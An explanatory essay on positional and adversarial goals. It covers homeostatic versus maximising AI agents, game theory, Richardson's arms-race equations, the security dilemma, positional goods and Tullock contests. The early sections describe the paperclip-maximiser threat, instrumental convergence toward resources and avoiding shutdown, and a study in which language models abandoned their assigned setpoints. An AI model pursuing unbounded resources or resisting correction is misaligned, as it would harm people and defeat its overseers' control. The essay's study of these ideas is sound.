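# Adversarial and positional goals: why "enough" depends on the opponent

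## Goals with a stopping point and goals set by rivals

A positional goal is one whose success depends on doing better than rivals, such as coming first in a race or holding the largest share of a market. An adversarial goal is one that another agent would gain by defeating and tries to defeat, such as a bank's goal of keeping its money from burglars. Many of the goals people pursue hardest, such as winning wars and elections, are both. Someone heating a house can decide beforehand how warm is warm enough, but a general or a chess player has to consider what the other side will do before judging how much is enough. Economists, biologists, game theorists and nuclear strategists have all worked on versions of this problem. It has also come up in AI safety, because one proposal for making AI systems less dangerous is to give them goals they can finish.

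### Regulators and maximisers

A thermostat has one of the simplest finishable goals. If its owner sets it to 20 degrees, it switches the boiler on when the room gets colder than that and off when the room is back at 20. Engineers call the 20 degrees a setpoint, which is the value, or range of values, that a system works to hold a quantity at. A regulator is a system that acts to bring a quantity to its setpoint and stops acting when it is there. The effort varies, since a night in January burns more gas than a night in April. But the target temperature stays the same, so an owner who knows how cold the winters get can buy a boiler of the right size and not have to revisit the choice.

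A maximiser always prefers more of some quantity, so it has no stopping point. The standard illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom (2003) gave an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where a superintelligent system with paperclips as its top goal converts the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The system bears nobody malice, but one more paperclip is always worth something to it. Other goals can lead to similar behaviour. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because resources and staying in operation help with nearly any final goal. An agent whose goal has no ceiling can always use more steel, money or freedom from interference.

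Some alignment researchers (people who work on getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) therefore want agents that stop at "enough". Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, has argued for this since 2017. His model is homeostasis, the way a living body keeps its temperature, water and food within a tolerable range. Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* proposes building homeostatic AI agents, which regulate several quantities at once, for which too much is as bad as too little. This is stricter than asking an agent not to try too hard, because excess defeats the objective it was meant to serve, as when drinking far too much water harms the drinker. A surplus of one quantity also doesn't make up for a shortage of another, just as eating a double dinner does nothing for thirst.

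Pihlakas offers a simple formula for the reward such an agent would receive:

Reward = − Σᵢ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of squared distances between each objective's actual value and its target (the setpoint). The weight *w* for each objective *i* reflects how much that objective matters. The highest possible reward is zero, which the agent gets only when every quantity is at its target.

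An agent aims to have 100 paperclips in the bin (weight 1) and 20 metres of wire in the store (weight 25). It has 90 paperclips and 21 metres of wire, so its reward is −(1 × 10² + 25 × 1²) = −125. Each paperclip uses a tenth of a metre of wire. Making one clip raises the reward to −101.25, a gain of 23.75. The gains shrink as the bin fills, and the tenth clip adds only 1.25, which brings the reward to zero. Ten more clips would leave the agent with 110 clips and 19 metres of wire, and its reward would fall back to −125. A paperclip maximiser would keep making clips past 100, using whatever other metal was in the workshop.

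The squaring also keeps the objectives in balance. One objective that is off by 10 adds 100 points to the penalty, while ten objectives that are each off by 1 add 10 points in total, so the agent does best by working on whichever objective is furthest from its target. When all of them are close, it can "settle to rest", as Pihlakas puts it. He expects such an agent to be easier to correct or switch off as well, because it assumes that people may change its targets and, once at rest, has no strong reason to stop them. He would also limit the safety checks, because an agent that had to be perfectly sure it had harmed nobody could use up the universe's resources on checking.

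All this describes how an agent would behave if it really had the goals in the formula, but giving it those goals is a separate problem. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, can hold a setpoint they are given. In the simplest of the four tasks, a quantity drifts at random by between −5 and +3 units a step, averaging −1, and the model chooses how much to add. It earns one point per unit added and loses ten points per unit of distance from the target whenever that distance exceeds ten. A model that starts on target and stays inside the band can therefore collect about 110 points from adding units over the 100 steps of a run. A single step spent 11 units too high loses it 110 points, so it gains nothing by adding units without limit.

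Even so, across the tasks the models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then began to ignore the targets, or to push one quantity up at the expense of the others, in some runs by ever larger amounts. Other runs went well to the end. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two small models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini), with ten runs of each, and the researchers sorted the failures by reading the logs. It is weak evidence about today's systems, but it does show that explaining a setpoint to a model and reporting the penalties at every step does not reliably make the model hold to that setpoint.

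*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also argues for restraint, but from more pessimistic premises. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper argues that developers never state exactly what they want, that training does not reliably instil even what they do state, and that strong optimisation turns these gaps into loss of control at a point nobody can locate in advance. It concludes that there should be a limit on how hard general-purpose AI systems optimise. This conclusion supports Pihlakas, but the argument also applies to homeostatic rewards, which training might fail to instil.

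Another argument for regulators is that others can predict them. In *faul sname's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, faul sname imagines an agent whose drives switch on when something runs low and switch off again afterwards. When thirsty, such an agent might betray a partner who stands between it and water, but the partner can anticipate this. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, could cooperate for decades and then turn on its partner for 0.01% more paperclips.

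One participant asked whether the agent also acts to lower the chance of being thrown off balance in future. If it does, the participant argued, it is really a maximiser of safety, and if it does not, it is probably not a very capable agent. faul sname answered that the drive could have a threshold, so that the agent reduces the risk only when it is too high.

That seems a good answer as long as the risk comes from something like the weather. A householder who wants the chance of a burst pipe below 1% can find out how much insulation that takes. If a neighbour is trying to burst the pipes, the threshold can stay at 1%, but the work needed to stay under it depends on the neighbour, who may get better at bursting them. Another participant in the thread objected that homeostatic agents would fail at jobs like fighting a war for roughly this reason.

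The formula has the same gap. It takes the targets as given, so a designer can write "one more than the rival has" instead of a number. The agent is then still a regulator, and it still stops whenever it is one ahead, but the rival decides when it must start again. If the rival pulls 20 ahead, the agent is 21 short of its target. At a weight of 1, the penalty is 21² = 441 points, compared with 100 for being ten paperclips short. The squaring was supposed to keep the agent balanced, but here it pulls the agent into the contest. Pihlakas recognises the general danger that an objective that always stays furthest from its target would take up all of the agent's attention. He thinks the agent would have to give up some such objectives.

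He also concedes that some useful goals have no setpoint, such as accumulating money and building guarantees against future risks. For these he proposes diminishing returns, where each extra unit is worth less than the one before. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), a set of simulated test environments for AI agents, uses homeostasis for bounded objectives and diminishing returns for unbounded ones. An agent with diminishing returns to money pursues it less as it gets rich and turns to its other goals, but an agent whose only goal is money never stops accumulating it.

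### Two tests

The wording of a goal does not always show whether it involves a rival, and adversarial goals are easy to confuse with positional ones, so a test for each is useful.

A goal is positional, or about relative standing, if raising everyone's result equally would bring nobody closer to achieving it.

One test of whether a goal is adversarial is to imagine replacing the opponent with a fixed random process, such as dice, whose odds stay the same whatever one does. If the effort needed to reach the goal kept changing with the opponent but would stay constant with the dice, the opponent was causing the changes and the goal is adversarial.

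The properties are independent, as four cases show.

| Goal | Raise everyone's result equally | Replace the opponent with a fixed random process | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating a room | Cold rooms become warm: success changes | There is no opponent to replace | Neither |
| Passing an exam graded on a curve | Every grade stays the same | The bar stays where it was | Positional |
| Keeping money in a bank vault | Every bank keeps more money: success changes | The strength needed stops moving | Adversarial |
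| Winning at chess or in war | The likely winner stays the same | The strength needed stops moving | Both |

Suppose 300 students sit the exam and the best 30 get an A. Getting an A is a positional goal, because ten extra marks for everybody would leave the same 30 on top. It isn't adversarial, even though each student would gain a little if a rival did badly, because the others don't respond to what any one student does. A student who works hard enough to gain 30 marks raises the class average by a tenth of a mark, which the other 299 don't notice. The task would be just as hard if you replaced their marks with random draws from last year's. The mark needed for an A may rise over the years as whole classes study more, but no single student's effort raises it. In a class of two with one A to give out, each student watches the other, so the exam becomes adversarial. Students who hide the library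 books from each other make it adversarial in a class of any size.

To protect the vault from a river, an engineer can look up how high the water has risen in the past century, build the floor above that level, and stop there, because flooding doesn't depend on the vault's design. Burglars adapt to the design, so if the bank fits a thicker door, some of them will bring a better drill.

Protecting a vault is not a positional goal, because a bank succeeds if its money is still there in the morning, whatever happens to the bank across the road. But a bank might pursue a positional aim as a means to that goal. If burglars look for the weakest door in the street, the bank might aim merely to have a better door than its neighbour. That aim is positional because thickening every door by the same amount leaves the same bank the easiest to rob.

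Chess passes both tests. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, predicts the score of a game from the difference between two ratings, so adding 100 points to both doesn't change the prediction. If the opponent is a program that picks legal moves at random, any decent club player will win practically every game, and another year of study won't improve their results. The same is true of war, though much less precisely.

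The two properties undermine fixed targets in different ways. A fixed target is a level of achievement or effort, set in advance, that counts as enough whatever the opponent does. With the curved exam, the required achievement changes, since 70 marks may earn an A one year and a B the next. The bank's standard of success, no money missing, is the same every year, but the effort needed to meet it changes.

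### Two hard cases

Market share is positional and profit is not, although both seem to measure the same commercial success. The positional test raises every competitor equally, and what counts as an equal raise depends on how the measure compares them. Share is a proportion, so the raise must be proportional too. If one firm sells 100 units and its only rival sells 300, the first firm's share is 25%, and it stays at 25% when both double their sales. Adding 100 sales to each would instead raise that share to a third (200 out of 600), wrongly suggesting that share is not positional. Marks and chess ratings are compared by differences, so adding the same amount to everyone is the right test for them.

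Profit is not positional on either reading. If every firm makes an extra million, every owner is a million richer. But profit can be adversarial, like the bank vault, when two firms split a market. Each gains by taking the other's customers and will answer a price cut with one of its own. A wheat farmer among thousands has no such opponent, because nobody changes a price in response to what one farm does, so the farmer's profit is like the heated room. A firm that wants to make money may therefore have a different kind of goal from a firm that wants to be the biggest, even if both face the same competitors. If the whole industry prospers equally in a year, only the firm that wants to make money can count that year as a success.

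A goal of winning a share can have a stopping point, as elections show. faul sname gives the leaders of a democracy as an example of agents with a satiable drive, since they want at least half of the voters on their side but do not then seek the highest possible approval. This may well be true of many politicians. Half is a fixed share of the vote, but the money, promises and canvassing needed to reach it depend on the other party, which also wants half, so no fixed amount of campaigning will secure the goal even though it has a stopping point.

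The other hard case comes from sport. An Olympic medal is positional, because if every finalist ran a tenth of a second faster, the same three would still win medals. A world record looks more like the thermostat's 20 degrees. Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, so a sprinter trying to break that record knows exactly what time to beat.

The positional test seems at first to agree, because if every sprinter now competing became faster, somebody might break the record who otherwise would not. But that raise leaves out the rival who matters, Bolt in 2009. Take a tenth off his time too and everyone is as far from the record as before. So breaking a record is a positional goal after all, only with a rival who has finished running. He cannot train harder because somebody is catching up. For the challenger 9.58 seconds works as a fixed target. The medallist has no equivalent, since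 the others in the final are alive and in training, and in longer races they also adjust their pace to one another on the track. (Keeping a record is different again from breaking one. The holder's time is fixed and everybody else can aim at it.)

### The argument against fixed targets

The record shows that having a rival is not enough to rule out a fixed target. A stronger argument is needed, and it has three premises:

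1. The level needed depends on the rival.
2. The rival raises its level in response to ours.
3. There is no level at which these responses stop.

If all of that is true, no target one side sets in advance will be enough, because the rival will respond in a way that makes it too low.

Let *x* be one's own level, *R(x)* the highest level the rival will reach in response to *x*, and *N(r)* the level one needs when the rival is at *r*. A fixed target exists if some *x* is still enough after the rival has responded, meaning that *x* ≥ *N(R(x))*. If success means being one unit ahead, for example, then *N(r)* = *r* + 1.

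Suppose first that the rival matches every level exactly, so that *R(x)* = *x*. Then all three premises hold, and no target *x* is enough because one always needs *x* + 1.

If either condition is dropped, the goal has a stopping point. If the level needed does not depend on the rival, as with the heated room, *N* is a fixed number that one can aim for. If the level depends on the rival but the rival does not respond, *R* is fixed instead. Against a rival who stays at 30, the level needed is 31, and the same reasoning applies to the sprinter and Bolt's record. The student in the class of 300 has a slightly harder time because the bar is uncertain, but past results show roughly where it will be, and a margin covers most of the remaining uncertainty.

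In the remaining case, the rival responds, but only up to a point. Suppose it can match any level up to 50 but no higher. Then 51 is enough. A burglar who hopes to steal a million will not knowingly spend two million to get in, so a bank may be able to install a door too strong to be worth drilling through, even though the burglar would have met any weaker door with a better drill.

A level can be enough even if the rival never stops responding. A rival that answers with 10 units plus half of whatever it faces will raise its level every time the other side does, and the first two premises are true of it without qualification. But it puts up only 21 units against 22, and only 30 against 40, so 22 is already enough. The third premise therefore has to mean that the responses keep pace at every level, not merely that they continue.

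Read that way, the third premise is by far the most demanding. An observer can check the other two by watching a contest for a while to see whether the rival's strength matters and whether the rival responds. But a long record of responses does not establish the third, because a rival that has matched every increase from 1 to 40 may be unable or unwilling to match 51. A single level that the rival cannot or will not match is enough to show that a fixed target exists, so anyone who denies that there is one has to explain why there is no such level, however high one goes.

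## How two rivals with modest aims can escalate without limit

Philosophers explained why there might be no such level long before anyone stated the problem mathematically. People who want only to keep what they have may still need more and more of it, because their rivals are in the same position and reason the same way.

### Hobbes, Rousseau and Clausewitz

Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known version of this argument in chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), where he attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He argues that people cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that they have now unless they acquire more. They may therefore seek more power even if they don't hope for greater pleasure and would be content with moderate power. Competitors want the same riches, honours and offices, and one of them gets these by killing, subduing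 or displacing another. So a person with limited desires can end up acting like a maximiser.

Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to keep everybody in order. Rousseau, in *Fragments of an Essay on The State of War*, an unfinished work of the mid-1750s, observed that nations have no such sovereign over them. People live under law as individuals, but their nations still live in the state of nature, so they are exposed to the evils of both conditions and get security from neither.

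Rousseau also thought that states were worse placed than people in the state of nature, because nature limits a person's size and how much he can enjoy. A rich man's stomach is no bigger than a poor man's. The state is an artificial body with no fixed size, so it can always grow, and it feels weak as long as some neighbour is stronger. Its size is positional, because it has to compare itself with others even to know how big it is. *The Paradox of “Just War” in Rousseau's Theory of Interstate Relations* (2015) points out that Rousseau, unlike Hobbes, therefore linked the appearance of war to the appearance of sovereign states.

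Ribeiro (2019), in *O problema das relações interestatais no pensamento político de Rousseau*, finds another reason in Rousseau's doubts about natural law, the moral code that many of his contemporaries thought bound people and states before anyone legislated. Following such a code benefits a state only if others follow it too, and nobody punishes the states that don't. In an early draft of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau imagines an independent man who might be just if he could be certain that everyone else would be, but who cannot see how his own moderation would protect him. Rousseau thought any sovereign state would reason the same way. According to the introduction to his essays in Liberty Fund's *Rousseau on War*, a federation of Europe was the only practicable way to abolish war.

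In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz described how two enemies who are already fighting escalate. He found three "reciprocal actions" that each push both sides towards an extreme. If only one side uses force without restraint, it gains an advantage, so neither can safely hold back. Each side must also aim to disarm the other, because an enemy who is not yet beaten may still win and dictate terms. Finally, each side matches its effort to the enemy's power of resistance, which is the product of the enemy's means and will, and exceeds it if it can. The enemy does the same, and in theory the increases have no end.

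Clausewitz then explained why real wars seldom go that way. The theory would hold if war were a single, isolated blow that settled everything. But wars grow out of earlier events, so each side can judge the other by what it is and does, and need not assume the worst. No country can use all its strength at once, because its fortresses, rivers and population stay where they are and allies often join late or not at all. The loser may see defeat as a temporary harm that later politics can repair. People who expect another chance hold back from making their greatest effort at the first. The political aim also matters, because a state that demands little can expect less resistance and will itself give up sooner.

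He gave two more reasons why armies do nothing for long spells. He thought defence much stronger than attack, so a side too weak to attack may still be strong enough to hold its ground and wait. Commanders also know far less about the enemy's position than their own and tend to overestimate the enemy's strength, so they hesitate.

Clausewitz's most important remark for the question of fixed targets is that restraint is also reciprocal. When one side does less out of weakness, the other has a real reason to do less too, so the mutual adjustment that drives effort up can also bring it down. He gives no rule for telling whether effort will rise or fall, but simple arithmetic provides one.

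### Two regulators that watch each other

Two regulators, A and B, both start at 100. Each aims to be 10 above the other's level in the previous round, and no higher. In the first round both move to 110, so they are level again. After five rounds both are at 150 and the gap is still zero.

Neither rival is greedy. Each is only ever 10 short of its target, so its penalty under Pihlakas's formula never grows. They would still escalate if they took turns, with A going to 110, B to 120 and then A to 130.

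If each rival instead aims for 80% of the other's last level, plus 30, the first step is still to 110 (0.8 × 100 + 30), but the later steps get smaller.

| Round | Each aims for the rival's level + 10 | Each aims for 0.8 × the rival's level + 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 118 |
| 3 | 130 | 124.4 |
| 4 | 140 | 129.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 133.6 |
| 20 | 300 | 149.4 |

Both settle at 150, where neither has a reason to move because 0.8 × 150 + 30 = 150. They start 50 below that level, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap. If they start at 200 instead, the same rule brings them down through 190 and 182 toward 150, which is Clausewitz's reciprocal restraint.

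The test from the argument against fixed targets gives the same result. A target *x* is enough if it is at least what A needs after B responds to it. In the first case A then needs *x* + 20, so no *x* is enough. In the second case A needs 0.8 × (0.8*x* + 30) + 30, or 0.64*x* + 54, which is no more than *x* once *x* reaches 150. So A could have gone straight to 150 and stayed there.

The aims in the first case contradict each other, since two rivals can't both be 10 ahead, but compatible aims can also lead to escalation. Suppose each rival aims for 1.2 times the other's level minus 10. Both would be content at 50, because 1.2 × 50 − 10 = 50. But if they start at 100, they go to 110, 122 and 136.4, moving further each round from the only level that would satisfy them both. The outcome depends on the strength of the reaction, meaning how much each side adds for every unit the other adds. If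 it is below 1, the race ends, but if it is above 1, the levels grow without limit unless the rivals start at or below the level that suits them both.

If the two sides react with different strengths, the race settles only if the product of those strengths is below 1. Suppose one side adds 1.2 units for each of its rival's, and the rival adds only 0.5 in return. With 30 added to each aim, as before, the first would settle at 165 and the second at 112.5. If both sides added 1.2, they would escalate without limit, so restraint by one side can be enough to end a race.

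Overestimating the rival speeds up a race between two regulators. If each side in the 0.8 case believes its rival to be 25% stronger than it is, each aims for the rival's true level plus 30 (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so the race that would have stopped at 150 continues without limit. Clausewitz expected this mistake to slow a war down, because commanders who overestimate the enemy wait.

### Richardson's equations

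Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, began to write equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the pair that made him famous among students of conflict. For two countries, A and B, they are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

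- *x* and *y* are the levels of arms of A and B, *t* is time, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which the two levels change.
- *k* and *l* are the reaction terms: how fast A arms for each unit that B has, and B for each unit that A has.
- *a* and *b* are the fatigue terms: how much each country's own arms slow down its further arming, for instance because they are expensive.
- *g* and *h* are the grievance terms: the constant push to arm that each country would feel even if neither had any arms.

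Richardson's countries are also regulators. The first equation can be rewritten as dx/dt = a × [(k/a)y + g/a − x], so A moves its arms towards a setpoint of k/a times B's level, plus g/a. With k/a = 0.8 and g/a = 30, this is the rule that settled at 150. Governments have sometimes announced such rules. Before the First World War, Smith notes, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined.

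At an equilibrium neither level changes, so both rates are zero, which gives ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the second for *y* and putting the result into the first gives abx = klx + kh + bg, and the same steps work for *y*:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

An equilibrium is of little use if the countries move away from it. To check, suppose that both are slightly off, by amounts that change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is a rate of growth. For the equations to hold, λ must satisfy (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or

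λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

With all four coefficients positive, this has two real solutions, which add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, the product is positive and the sum negative, so both solutions are negative and any departure from the equilibrium dies away. If ab is less than kl, one solution is positive, and the arms levels generally move away from the equilibrium exponentially. The condition for stability is therefore ab > kl, and dividing by ab gives the earlier rule about the product of the reactions, (k/a) × (l/b) < 1.

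If a = b = 2, g = h = 3, and both countries react with the same strength k, the equilibrium level for each is 3/(2 − k).

| Reaction (k = l) | Level at which both settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 15 |
| 1.9 | 30 |
| 2 | None |

When the reaction strength is 2, the reaction cancels the fatigue, and two equally armed countries each add 3 units of arms per unit of time forever. Above 2, the growth accelerates. The grievances affect only how high the stable cases settle, so doubling both grievances would double every level in the table but leave the limit at 2.

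Just below the limit, a small rise in the reaction, from 1.8 to 1.9, doubles the level at which the race ends. In its early years, a race that will end at 30 also looks much like one that will never end. Both of the rules for A and B, for example, began with a step from 100 to 110.

Adding rivals can remove the limit on escalation. Smith points out that three countries may be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 2 and a reaction of 1.2 to each rival. Any two countries settle, because each reacts by 1.2 for each unit its rival adds, which is less than its fatigue. With a third country, each faces two rivals. When all three add one unit, each reacts by 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4, which is more than its fatigue.

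An unstable race can't go on forever in the real world. Richardson suggested that exponential growth could lead to war, and Smith adds that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. Fatigue only crudely represents the burden of effort, which in many contests stops the rivals well before war or bankruptcy.

### How well the equations fit real rivalries

Richardson's arms race model has generally fitted the data badly. Richardson found that military spending by the two alliances that went to war in 1914 grew roughly exponentially from 1908, and he took this as support for the model. But as Smith explains, a country with a powerful arms industry could produce the same growth without a rival, and so could two countries that were both responding to a third. Richardson also noted that other conflicts had broken out without a preceding arms race.

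Later researchers estimated the equations directly to see whether each country's arms depended on the other's. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find limited evidence of stable equations of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan looked like a better case because their military spending followed a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down about the time both became nuclear powers. *Arms Race Modeling* took twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in arms races and tested statistically whether one country's past spending helped to predict the other's. In most pairs, the two countries' spending was independent.

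Lowe and Alcock (1969), in *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, replaced arms spending with total casualties and reported that the escalation in Vietnam did follow the equations. One good fit is weak evidence, though, because researchers can choose what *x* and *y* measure, which years to include and what else to control for. Smith warns that they can keep searching until some combination confirms what they already believed.

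The model's poor record does not show that rivals ignore each other. Spending measures what goes into an army, not what the army can do, and a rival may respond with something different in kind, as when builders redesigned castles to withstand better siege guns. But the record does count against the assumption that rivals answer each increase with one of their own at every level, and the argument against fixed targets depends on that assumption. Some critics reject the idea that states arm in reaction to each other and think they arm mainly for domestic reasons. If so, a rival may be heavily armed without responding much to anyone.

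Richardson claimed less for his equations than his followers sometimes have. He wrote that the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Two controllers and one variable

Richardson's countries and the regulators A and B compare themselves with each other, but escalation can also happen between agents that take no interest in each other, if they try to control the same thing. William Powers, an American engineer, developed this account of conflict in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He held that people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to internal setpoints, and that conflict arises when two of them try to keep the same variable at different setpoints. The sociologist Kent McClelland later simulated these conflicts on a computer.

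A heater set to 24 degrees and a cooler set to 20 share a room that is 22 degrees when both are off. Every hour, the heater increases its output by one degree of warming for each degree the room is below 24, and the cooler increases its output by one degree of cooling for each degree the room is above 20. In the first hour, the heater adds 2 degrees of warming and the cooler adds 2 degrees of cooling, so the room stays at 22. After five hours, the heater is producing 10 degrees of warming and the cooler 10 degrees of cooling, and the room is still at 22.

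If the cooler can manage at most 10 degrees of cooling, the contest ends in the sixth hour. The heater goes up to 12 degrees of heating, which brings the room to 24, and then stops increasing its output, while the cooler runs at full power and achieves nothing. The heater's owner has won, but used 12 degrees of heating where 2 would have been enough without the cooler.

Each machine had a fixed setpoint that did not depend on the other machine. The temperature settled at once, but the machines' efforts did not settle until one of them reached its limit. The thermometer showed no sign of conflict before the sixth hour. The outcome depended on capacity, so an owner who understands this has a reason to buy a bigger machine beforehand. This is Hobbes's problem again, even though both owners only wanted to be comfortable.

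The machines escalate because each keeps adding output for as long as its error remains. If each instead supplied only one degree of heating or cooling per degree of error, both outputs would stay at 2 and the room at 22 degrees. Neither owner would be satisfied, but the effort would be limited. Accepting a range of temperatures works better still. If the heater's owner accepts 21 to 25 degrees and the cooler's owner accepts 19 to 23, then 22 suits both and neither machine needs to run. McClelland's simulations support this logic, but we can't use them to estimate how many human quarrels work this way.

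### The security dilemma

The two owners could have avoided most of this by asking what temperature the other would accept. Asking works less well for governments, because a state that plans to attack will also say that it only wants to be safe. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, examined this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma, which John Herz had named in 1950, is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. If a country buys tanks to guard its border, it can also use them to invade. Its neighbour can't tell what the tanks are for, so it buys tanks too, and to the first country this looks like proof that the neighbour was hostile all along.

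Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends heavily on two conditions. The first is whether defence or offence has the advantage. He judged this by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack, and by whether a state with a given force does better to strike or to wait. The second is whether states can tell defensive weapons and deployments from offensive ones. Combining the two conditions gives four situations.

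| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell defence from offence | The most dangerous case: states that want only safety arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be safe at once |
| States can tell defence from offence | States can show that they want only safety, but attack still pays and an aggressor is a real threat | The safest case: a state can protect itself without threatening anyone |

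In Richardson's terms, an advantage for defence weakens each country's reaction to its rival's arms. Suppose one unit of arms used in defence offsets two used in attack. Each country then needs half of what its rival has, plus, say, 30 in reserve, and both can stop at 60. If it takes two defending units to offset one attacking unit, each country needs twice what its rival has, and no level satisfies both. It also helps if countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A neighbour can then ignore walls and minefields and respond only to what could be used against it, so a country can add to its defences without setting off a reaction.

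Jervis recognised that many weapons serve both attack and defence, and that even a fortress can help an attacker, because a country that needs fewer troops to hold one border can send the rest across another. His analysis applies mainly to states that would be content with safety. A state intent on conquest keeps arming whether or not its neighbours look threatening, and their restraint may encourage it to attack.

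States also act on whether they believe offence or defence has the advantage. In 1914 many European leaders expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, and prepared accordingly. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that defence was stronger, as Clausewitz had thought, but by then the armies had mobilised.

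## How much effort a contest rewards: prizes, status and market share

In Richardson's model, countries react to each other's arms without considering what winning is worth. People who compete for a job, a house or a customer usually do consider it, and many drop out when competing would take more effort or money than the prize is worth. Economists have studied both why people want to be ahead of others and how much effort it makes sense to put into it.

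### Positional goods

The British economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for things that people value because others have less of them. Economic growth can give every household a washing machine, but it can't give everybody a senior post or the quietest house in town. Hirsch compared competition for positional goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

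The American economist Robert Frank describes how competition for status affects spending. When rich families build bigger houses, they change what looks normal to the families just below them, who then spend more too, and so on down the income scale. Frank calls this an expenditure cascade. He argues that people spend too much on things others can see and compare, and put too little into things that are harder to compare, such as savings and free time.

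Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health for *Is More Always Better?* (1998), to test how much people care about their position relative to others. They asked each person to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent earns $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000. In the second, the respondent earns $100,000 and others earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their real income to be ahead. Concern about position was among the strongest for attractiveness and intelligence and the weakest for vacation time, according to *Mea Culpa*, an Overcoming Bias blog post that collects such surveys.

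To see what the income choice implies, suppose a person's satisfaction equals their own income minus a weight *g* times the average income of others. In thousands of dollars, the first world scores 50 − 25*g* and the second 100 − 200*g*. The scores are equal when *g* is 2/7, or about 0.29, so anyone with a higher weight prefers the first world. If half the respondents chose that world, the middle respondent's weight was about 0.29. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) estimated that about 45% of the benefit people get from a higher income comes from the rise in their relative income, which corresponds to a weight of 0.45.

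Later surveys mostly agree on which goods are positional. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) questioned a random sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were much more positional than leisure, as Frank would expect. Solnick and Hemenway's follow-up to their own survey, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005), found health and safety among the least positional concerns. Researchers agree less about who cares most about relative position. Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of gender, while other work that Overcoming Bias quotes found that women cared more about relative income than men did.

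The respondents were choosing between imaginary worlds, and nobody actually had to give up $50,000. Their answers are decent evidence that many people care about their position, but we can't infer much from them about what those people would do to improve it. How hard someone works to stay ahead also depends on the value of being ahead, how demanding the work is and what the others do.

### The Tullock contest

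The American economist Gordon Tullock studied firms that lobby a government for a privilege, such as a monopoly. All of them pay to lobby, but only one gets the privilege. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces the literature on such contests to papers Tullock published in 1967 and 1974.

The standard model works like a raffle. If one contestant puts in *x* units of effort and the other *y*, the first wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*), just as someone who holds 30 of the 40 tickets in a raffle has a 75% chance. Let the prize be worth *V* and each unit of effort cost *c*. The first contestant's expected gain is then

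V × x/(x + y) − cx

The best response is the level of effort that makes this as large as possible, given what the rival does. A small extra unit of effort raises the expected winnings by Vy/(x + y)², which is the slope of the first term, and costs *c*. The contestant should keep adding effort while it brings in more than it costs, and stop when the two are equal:

Vy/(x + y)² = c

Solving for *x* gives the best response:

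x = √(Vy/c) − y

Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, so this is a maximum. If the rival's effort is V/c or more, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the best response is zero effort.

At an equilibrium each side's effort is a best response to the other's. Two identical contestants make the same effort there, so *y* can be replaced by *x*. That gives 2x = √(Vx/c), and therefore

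x = V/(4c)

With a prize of 100 and effort at 1 a unit, each side spends 25. Each wins half the time and expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25. The best response to other levels looks like this:

| Rival's effort | Best response | Chance of winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 40% | 16 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

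Until the rival's effort reaches 25, a contestant responds to any increase by raising its own effort, as Richardson's countries do. Above 25, the contestant cuts back as the rival's effort rises, and at 100 it gives up. If two rivals start at 1 and keep responding to each other's last move, their efforts rise to 9, then 21, then 24.8, and settle at 25.

So a costly contest has a stopping point, and a contestant can set a fixed target. A contestant who commits to *z* units against a rival who responds as well as possible wins with probability √(cz/V). Winning with probability *p* therefore takes p²V/c units. When V/c is 100, that is 36 units for a 60% chance, 64 for 80%, and 100 for certainty.

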